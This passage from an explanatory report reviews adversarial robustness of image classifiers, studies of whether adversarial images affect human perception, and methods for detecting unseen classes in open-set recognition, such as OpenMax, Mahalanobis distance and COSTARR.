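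Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained ones averaged 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 (at the 8/255 limit) and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet (at 4/255). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the difference was 17.5 points. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but the difference among exact matches alone was 7.9 points.

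These averages include networks from as early as 2018 and probably overstate the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs for recent ones. The account based on fragile features still predicts some loss. If those features help with ordinary photographs, a network that can't rely on them has less information. Combining a robust network with a standard one is a partial remedy. One such combination in the ranking by Croce and colleagues reaches 95.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 69.7% robust accuracy.

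Adversarial training doesn't protect against every other kind of change. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The standard network got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 test.

### The best robust accuracies so far

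The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench is 73.7%, achieved by a network from Bartoldson and colleagues that classifies 93.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. The network from Madry and colleagues, listed under 2018, scores 44.0%. For ImageNet, the best result Croce and colleagues list is 59.7%, with 78.6% on unaltered photographs. An attacker can still overturn more than a fifth of each leading network's correct answers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks still draw the boundaries between categories differently from people.

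Many other defences failed once researchers attacked them properly. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list have robust accuracies below 2%, although all four classify about 90% of ordinary photographs correctly. Some defences only make the slopes hard to compute, which stops a simple attack but doesn't remove the perturbations that fool the network. RobustBench therefore excludes most networks that use randomness or other means to make their slopes hard to compute, and it lowers a score when someone finds a better attack. One network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a better attack cut this to 73.1%. Bunzel counts only AutoAttack results and so lists that network as the most robust.

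The ranking's newest entries date from 2024, and it leaves out some strong results. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned web images. The network beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. The best earlier network on RobustBench scores 59.6%, so the new figure would be about 71%.

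### Does more data solve the problem?

More training data does help somewhat against visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used coloured masks, inserted objects, corruptions and style changes, with no limit on the size of the changes. They call these attacks, but most of them count as corruptions or style changes in this report.

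The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that a change makes wrong. For a training set of n images, the average rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = 55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n$$

in percent. Ten times as much data therefore lowered the rate by about 3 points, and the line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. Ten times as many weights went with a drop of 13.4 points. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the formula may credit data with some of the benefit of size. The quality of the data seemed to matter as well. The best result, 10.3%, came from a version of DINOv2, which learned from a carefully selected collection less than a hundredth the size of some of the others.

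Ordinary training on more images evidently doesn't remove the weakness to adversarial perturbations. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 0%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images also fell to 0%.

Combining large data with adversarial training works much better. Wang and colleagues trained their own model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B. During training, the attack altered each picture to move its code away from the right caption and towards wrong ones, and the image encoder learned to match the altered picture to the right caption anyway. Earlier researchers had saved computing time by adversarially training OpenAI's finished CLIP a little further on ImageNet. The table compares ΔCLIP with TeCoA, the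 most robust of those earlier models. One of the test sets is ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

TeCoA kept most of its accuracy on ImageNet, which it had trained on, but lost a lot on ObjectNet. ΔCLIP avoided most of this loss and was also more robust on both sets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ΔCLIP is larger than OpenAI's CLIP and trained on more images. Adversarial training may therefore lower accuracy more than ΔCLIP's small loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs suggests.

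Other researchers have looked for ways to keep CLIP's general abilities with fewer resources. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses attacked web images and their captions instead of ImageNet for the extra training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) keeps ImageNet but adds a description of each object's properties to its name, which made CLIP more robust on other image sets.

Scale probably can't close the whole gap with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula for the loss:

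$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is now the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%.

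Getting that far would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record network needed a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate extends the fitted curve a very long way and assumes no better training methods, so it is more useful as a sign that scale alone is impractical than as a forecast. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also get only about 90% of these attacked images right, because some no longer look like their labeled class, so 100% would not be the right target.

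## Are people affected by adversarial images, and do adversarially trained networks see as people do?

Early accounts of adversarial images assumed that the images fool only machines. That assumption combines three claims about people: that they can't detect the change, that they can't guess the machine's answer, and that they don't misperceive the object. People would be vulnerable in the way networks are only if they misperceived the object. Someone may notice an odd grain in a photograph of a cat, and even work out that a network would call it a dog, while still plainly seeing a cat.

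### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial images make people misperceive objects. Because nobody can compute a perturbation directly against a human brain, they computed perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once and hoped that these would also fool people. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. The researchers wanted changes that people could see on the screen but that wouldn't affect which object they saw if they had time to look.

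Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of noise, and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog or spider and snake. Because any added pattern might lower accuracy by making the picture messier, people also saw control images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Two networks not used to make the perturbations gave the attacker's answer 57% to 89% of the time when the perturbation was upright, but the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers.

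People made slightly more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of the difference may have arisen because the perturbation covered important details. Fifty other people, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls.

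Another condition makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to lost detail. People saw, for example, an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog", and had to choose between cat and dog. They picked the target class more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the perturbation gave them some information about that class. This doesn't show that anyone saw a dog, because "airplane" wasn't an option and the bias was reliable only among the quicker responses.

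### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict what a machine had called an image. Many of the images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as an object, rather than altered photographs. AlexNet classified one golden blob, for instance, as a "bagel". When all 48 possible labels were on the screen, 88% of people chose the network's label more often than chance. When people were asked what the image showed, rather than what the machine had called it, 90% did.

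These percentages count people, not answers. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, and someone with two matches counted fully towards the 88%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculate that about 45% of blindfolded people would pass the same test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of matching answers:

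| Images | Answers to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with a random wrong label | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
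| Computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The agreement is real but mostly weak, and it depends on which wrong labels people can choose. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the abstract patterns and replaced the random alternative labels with ones that shared an obvious feature with the picture. The network labelled one pattern with a glowing orange curve a "volcano", and the new alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. People had apparently been ruling out labels that didn't fit the colours or curves.

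Using different patterns for the same ten classes could also push agreement between people and networks far above chance or below it. With a new set of static-like images, people agreed with the networks only at chance level, although the networks classified every image confidently. Dujmović and colleagues also picked patterns on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed, in case these contained something more general. When the wrong labels named similar-looking objects, people still matched the networks less often than chance.

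Zhou and Firestone's experiments are good evidence that people can sometimes guess the machine's answer for these images. This is a much weaker claim than saying that people misperceive the images, which Zhou and Firestone don't say. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and that a classifier's output can't show the difference because the classifier must pick a label. They also doubted that people could decipher perturbations like those in the previous section, which make minuscule changes to every pixel.

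### Small changes without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues tested the small perturbations that Zhou and Firestone had left out. In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

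About 56% of the time across the four perturbation sizes, the 389 people chose the copy that the networks favoured, against 50% by chance. Even with a perturbation of two levels, half the usual ImageNet limit, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. Sharpness or visible damage can't easily explain the human result, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question.

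A separate experiment compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a transformer. People more often judged the transformer's images closer to the target class, and its perturbations contained more edge-like structure. Human vision therefore seems to pick up some of the same faint patterns that networks use, which is consistent with the theory of fragile features.

However, people can register a pattern without misperceiving the object. Both pictures in the experiment showed the same omelette, so people could base their answers only on the pattern. When people had to name the object in a single perturbed picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

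### Using robust networks to change what people see

The perturbations in these studies came mainly from ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks turn out to be much better at finding changes that affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used several versions of ResNet-50 to alter photographs of animals. They limited the overall size of each change, defined as

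$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

where δᵢ is the change to one of the image's 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale, and the limit was 30. That is modest compared with the distance between photographs, but large compared with a standard attack. Changing every number by the usual 4 levels gives a total of only about 6, while a total of 30, spread evenly, would change each number by about 20 levels.

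People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine animal categories. When the pictures had been altered using a robust network, about 90% of answers didn't match the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular animal, people picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, didn't work either. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short viewing time doesn't explain the result.

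Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misclassified some CIFAR-10 pictures that came from attacks on a robust network. Extra time didn't always help people find the original class.

People's changed answers may have been reasonable rather than misperceptions. Elsayed and colleagues note that an altered photograph no longer records a real scene, so it is hard to say what the correct answer is. If someone uses a robust network to add enough bird-like detail to a picture of a dog, a person who says "bird" may be describing the new picture accurately. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid for this reason.

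The result is stronger evidence about the networks than about how easily people are fooled. Unlike an ordinary network, a robust one mostly changes its answer when a picture changes in ways that matter to people. But people still differed from the robust network, since they needed changes about twice as large as a second copy of it did to be fooled as often.

Adversarial training may also help with some larger, more visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues laid geometric masks over photographs from ten classes. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while several of the five networks got much worse even at the easy level. A ResNet-50 with extra adversarial training held up considerably better.

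Adversarial training doesn't seem to fix the opposite problem, in which a network keeps its answer when people would change theirs. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered pictures heavily while keeping a network's original answer. CIFAR-10 photographs turned into coloured noise, yet the network still gave the right label with almost complete confidence. A second network classified only 49% of the most heavily altered images correctly. People also did much worse than the first network, although only five took part. Adversarial training did not make these images harder to produce, which makes sense because it trains a network to ignore small changes, not to detect when a large change has destroyed the object.

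### Images on which networks disagree

A network can agree with people on ordinary photographs for the wrong reasons. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces that the camera leaves in the image, which works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. They therefore create controversial stimuli, images that two networks classify differently, so that at least one network must fail to predict people's answer.

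Golan and colleagues tried this with seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people. When both models in a pair were ordinary networks, the resulting images didn't look to people like any of the ten classes. The two adversarially trained networks predicted people's judgements better than the ordinary networks did. A hybrid model, which had learned both what images in general look like and how to classify them, did better still. None of the models predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

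In their 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues applied the same idea to four of the most robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They made each image as follows:

1. They picked two networks, A and B, and gave each a different target class, such as lion for A and race car for B.
2. They used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, to turn a list of numbers into a picture. This kept the pictures full of object-like forms, whereas changing pixels freely often produces something like noise.
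3. A search program tried 22 lists at a time and moved towards those that made both networks more confident in their own targets. For a picture x, it minimised

$$L(x) = -\log p_A(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log p_B(\text{race car} \mid x)$$

4. They ran the search at least eight times for each combination of networks and classes, and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

L approaches zero only when A is nearly certain of a lion and B is nearly certain of a race car. The experiment used 1,008 images, three for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Sixty people chose between the two target classes with no time limit, and each image received ten judgements.

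| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images made to split them from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images made with other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other people | 85.0–86.8% |

The figures near 50% need careful reading because agreement averaged over all four networks had to be about 50%, however good or bad the networks were. On every image, the two networks gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of those answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of the two networks.

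The method allowed an individual network to score well above 50%. A network that closely matched human vision would have predicted people's answers better than the other networks in most comparisons. Reznik and colleagues tested this by using each network's predictions in turn to simulate human answers. The network used to generate the answers scored 85.5% to 87.9%, even on images made to split it from the others. With real human answers, no network stood out. None did better on images where all ten people agreed, so human uncertainty doesn't explain the result.

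The 17 other networks give a fairer idea of the distance from people, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. They agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. This figure doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, since two similar networks had disagreed on every image. More robust networks were not reliably closer to people. But the study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that adversarial training does have this effect.

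Gaziv and colleagues started from existing images and searched nearby, whereas the generated images could lie far from any photograph. Adversarial training controls a network's outputs only close to its training images, so it may align networks with people there and leave the boundaries between categories wrong elsewhere. The type of limit used in training may matter too. Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest effects from networks trained with a limit on the overall size of the change, and much weaker effects from networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. All four networks in the 2026 study were trained with the per-pixel limit.

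### How different are people and networks?

Ordinary networks differ from people partly in how strongly they respond to adversarial images. The same faint patterns push both in the same direction, but a change of two levels moved people's choices 2 points from chance and a network's choices 35 points. In practice, the network gives a wrong answer while the person still sees the right object.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss the smallest perturbations because of the limits of human eyesight, in which case these perturbations would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on objects with unusual colours or poses, which people see perfectly well. Eyesight may therefore explain part of the difference between people and networks, but not all of it.

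The experiments also give people an advantage that is hard to remove. An attacker can use a network's weights to find its worst perturbation, but people have only faced perturbations computed for networks. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that each person may have their own weaknesses, which nobody can find without similar access to the brain. People resist most attacks designed for ordinary networks, but we don't know how they would fare against one designed for people.

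Robust networks classify images more like people than standard networks do. For images close to ordinary photographs, the remaining difference seems to be mostly one of degree, with people tolerating changes about twice as large. For images further from these photographs, robust networks can confidently choose one category when nearly everyone chooses another, and making networks more robust to small perturbations has not so far removed this disagreement.

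## Why does a classifier give a confident answer for an object it was never taught?

The giraffe from the first section belongs to none of its classifier's sixteen classes, yet classifiers often label such images with high confidence. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known objects while rejecting unknown ones.

### A fixed total shared among the listed classes

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes and leaves nothing for "something else". Suppose that a classifier of cats, dogs and bears gives the giraffe scores of 6, 1 and 1. Its confidence in "cat" is then

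$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{1}+e^{1}} = \frac{403.4}{408.9} \approx 0.987$$

Any image with scores of 6, 1 and 1 gets the same 98.7% confidence, whether it shows a cat, a giraffe or a car park. Doubling the scores to 12, 2 and 2 raises the confidence to more than 99.9%, even though the ranking of the classes stays the same.

Because only the differences between scores matter, scores of 1, −4 and −4 also give 98.7%. A giraffe that only faintly resembles a cat may still get a confident "cat" label, as long as it resembles a dog and a bear even less.

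Softmax can represent uncertainty, since three equal scores give each class a third of the probability. But ordinary training doesn't teach a network to give a giraffe equal scores, because every training image belongs to a listed class. The giraffe's scores depend on whatever features it shares with the known animals, such as brown patches or thin legs.

Adding a class called "other" is only a partial solution. Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that an engineer can collect examples of some irrelevant objects but not of every object that might turn up.

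### Confidence far from the training data

For a broad family of networks, extreme confidence on some inputs is a mathematical certainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which include the standard ResNets. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The proof goes roughly as follows:

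1. Each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the score of class k is a linear function of the input x, namely v_k · x + a_k.
2. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns. Each pattern holds in one region of the space of possible inputs. These regions have flat sides and no dents, so a straight line that leaves a region never comes back to it.
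3. Take almost any input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The inputs αx lie on a straight line. The line can't return to a region and will eventually run out of new ones, so beyond some value of α it stays in a single region for good.
4. In that last region the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. One class has the largest v_k · x, and its lead over all the others grows without limit as α increases.
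5. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, if there are ten classes and the leading class is ahead of each of the others by 0.5α, its confidence is 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20.

The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights v_k in the region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help, because the top score's lead still grows without limit. Some other designs avoid the problem, such as radial basis function networks. Their scores depend on the distance to stored examples and fall to zero far from them, so every class ends up with about the same probability.

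The theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence on valid images, because pixel values can't exceed 1 and αx soon stops being an image as α grows. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 8.1. When they moved the out-of-range values back within the limits to make the inputs valid images again, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to vision transformers, because their attention layers aren't linear even within a region.

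More importantly, the theorem doesn't explain confident answers for a giraffe, because a photograph of a giraffe isn't far from the training data in the theorem's sense. It has the same brightness range, grass and sky as other animal photographs. Another experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that confidence far from the training data and confidence on unseen classes are largely separate problems. They trained a network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when it received noise, including the most misleading noise an attack could find. The table shows average confidence for CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training and with this extra training.

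| Test images | Ordinary training | With training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other animals and objects) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. The extra training eliminated the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, but made no difference for photographs of other animals and objects.

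### Ways to flag an unseen class

The simplest detector rejects an image when the classifier's confidence is below some cut-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for other methods. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so a high enough cut-off could separate most of the digits from most of the Omniglot characters.

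The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s is the detector's score, with higher values for images that seem known, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{known image}) > s(\text{unknown image})\big)$$

for one randomly chosen image of each kind, with ties counting as half. Suppose that three known images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unknown images have 0.80 and 0.50. In five of the six possible pairs the known image has the higher confidence, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

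Using the classifier's confidence to separate digits from Omniglot characters gave an AUROC of 0.96. Using it to separate digits from printed letters gave 0.85, even though the classifier's average confidence in its answers for the letters was 92%. Confidence can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking images.

A simple variant uses the highest raw score instead of the highest probability. It can distinguish scores of 6, 1 and 1 from scores of 1, −4 and −4, which softmax converts to the same probabilities.

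Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class after training:

1. For each class, it averages the raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. The average for hammerhead sharks has a high score for "hammerhead", fairly high scores for other sharks and low scores for baseballs.
2. It records how far training images lie from their own class's average, and fits a curve to the largest of these distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that the image is an outlier.
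3. For a new image, it lowers the scores of the top ten classes according to these probabilities, and gives the amount it took away to the "unknown" class.
4. It applies softmax to all the classes, now including "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

If step 3 took 90% off the giraffe's score for "cat" and left the other two scores unchanged, the scores would be 0.6 for cat, 1 for dog, 1 for bear and 5.4 for unknown. Softmax would then give "unknown" a probability of about 97%.

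Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 other categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best cut-off, or about 4% of the total. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, but it tended to fail to reject close relatives of known classes, because an unknown species of shark, for example, produces much the same pattern of scores as a known one.

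Another group of methods measures distance in feature space. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores, and they form a vector z for each image. If μ_k is the average vector for class k and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d_k^2 = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

The detector rejects an image that is far from every class. The covariance matrix Σ gives a deviation more weight in directions where known images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first and 100 for the second.

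In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The set can include a "joker" that stands for all labels absent from the data. Without the joker, a 90% rate can be impossible to achieve. For example, if a fifth of new images show new classes, sets of known labels will miss the right one at least 20% of the time.

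To decide whether the joker is necessary, the simplest version of the method counts the labels that appear exactly once among n labelled examples. If there are M₁ of them, it computes (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.05 for 49 such labels among 999 examples. Many one-off labels suggest that more new labels will appear, so the method leaves the joker out only when this value is small enough. The guarantee holds on average over all images, and it requires new images to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

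### Near and far unseen classes

Detectors work much better on some unseen classes than on others. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard set of tests, distinguishes near cases, which differ from the training images only in class, from far cases, which also differ obviously in style or source. For ImageNet classifiers, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) uses two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Its far sets include iNaturalist (photographs of plants) and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

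The line between near and far is partly a matter of judgement. A survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near. Still, detectors find some sets consistently harder than others. These AUROC values for an ImageNet classifier come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026):

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
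|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Highest raw score | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ViM (combines features and scores) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A method with a fairly high AUROC can still make many mistakes. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of known objects, ViM wrongly accepts 3% of the iNaturalist images, 44% of the NINCO images and 73% of the SSB-hard images.

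ResNet-50 shows the same pattern. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), a detector called ReAct, which limits unusually strong feature responses, scored about 0.73 on SSB-hard, 0.82 on NINCO and 0.95 on iNaturalist.

Near classes are harder partly because they share more features with the known ones. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse unseen classes with similar known ones at high confidence. Lang sorted unseen classes by how many steps they are from the known classes in a family tree of labels, so an unseen dog breed is closer to the known dog breeds than an unseen kind of furniture is.

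Another reason is that some of the "unknown" images aren't unknown. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, cite an earlier finding that more than 40% of the collection behind SSB-hard overlaps with ImageNet's own classes. An image of a known class should look known, so a detector that is working properly loses marks for it. Suppose that exactly 40% of SSB-hard showed known classes, and that detectors scored those images like any other known image. They would contribute an AUROC of 0.5, and a measured value of 0.77 would mean a true value of 0.95:

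$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

That is probably too generous, because scores are also well below 0.95 on NINCO, which was designed to avoid such overlap. NINCO is therefore the better test for near classes, and SSB-hard makes detectors look worse than they are.

On far test sets, whose pictures differ greatly from the training data, a detector may recognise that a picture comes from a different collection without noticing that the object is new. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* traces an inflated gain in detection to this.

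With better features, detectors get nearly perfect scores on some of the older tests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) computed Mahalanobis distances from the features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without class labels. AUROC averaged 0.99 over nine tasks.

These methods still fail on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar objects from ImageNet's validation set, so style and source should give detectors few clues. It tested 21 detectors on networks up to the largest DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion weights, and concluded that neither stronger networks nor better detectors were enough.

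### Missing features and ignored features

Detectors that use class scores may respond only to the absence of familiar features, an idea from 2022 called the familiarity hypothesis. A giraffe lacks a cat's face and ears, so its score for "cat" tends to be lower than a real cat's. Its long neck may have no effect, because the network could learn to tell the listed classes apart without a feature for long necks.

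Researchers who support the hypothesis trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images from the other four classes. In another experiment, the researchers blurred the known objects in photographs and left the backgrounds sharp. A detector's AUROC for telling known from unseen objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. Hiding the familiar features of known objects had made the detector rate them as almost as novel as unseen ones.

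If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should also make the opposite mistake. A photo of a cat beside a giraffe would contain all the usual cat features, so the detector would miss the giraffe. In anomaly detection, the search for images that are unusual in any way, *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) similarly concludes that methods relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of something new.

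The hypothesis also predicted that the highest raw score would work better than Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the listed classes. On the split of CIFAR-10, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for Mahalanobis distance. This result has reversed with newer networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a version of Mahalanobis distance was the best detector for six of eight networks, although it led the next best by only 2 to 3 points in the cases listed.

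This reversal is compatible with the hypothesis, since many newer networks learned from much more varied images and may well have features for long necks. In the proponents' own tests, training on 80 extra classes alongside ten known ones raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. But the reversal suggests that the original results depended on the networks' narrow training, and that distance can be a good sign of novelty when the features are rich enough.

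Rabinowitz and colleagues offer another explanation, the attenuation hypothesis. A network may have a feature for long necks because it helps to recognise ostriches. In the last layer, the weight connecting this feature to "cat" is close to zero, so the network can detect a long neck while its score for "cat" barely changes. Suppose a cat-like pattern has a strength of 4 and a weight of 1.5, while the neck has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.01. The score for "cat" is 6.05 with the neck and 6 without it.

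Their detector, COSTARR, uses the features both before and after this weighting. If F is the feature vector and W_m the weights for the top class m, it forms a longer vector C from F and the products F_iW_{m,i}. It then compares C with μ, the average of such vectors over correctly classified training images of class m:

$$S = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C\cdot\mu}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)$$

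Here λ is the top raw score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The fraction is 1 if C and μ point in the same direction and falls as the pattern departs from the usual one.

For one ImageNet class, the average raw score was 8.96 for real members and only slightly lower, 8.14, for the most confident unknown images. The average COSTARR scores for the same two groups were 0.65 and 0.37. On NINCO, using COSTARR instead of the highest probability raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.82 for ResNet-50 and from 0.84 to 0.91 for Hiera-H, a large transformer.

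COSTARR clearly works, but the evidence that it works for the proposed reason is weaker. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tried versions that used only the features before weighting or only those after it. They used a combined measure of classifying known objects and rejecting unknown ones, where higher is better. These are the results on NINCO:

| Version | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| After weighting only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
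| Before weighting only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

On Hiera-H, the weighted features alone did almost as well as the full method. If weighting had destroyed the important information, they should have done much worse. Most of COSTARR's advantage on Hiera-H probably comes from comparing each image with the usual pattern for its class. The ResNet-50 result fits the attenuation hypothesis better. But the reduced versions also chose the class by similarity instead of by score, which may have caused part of the drop.

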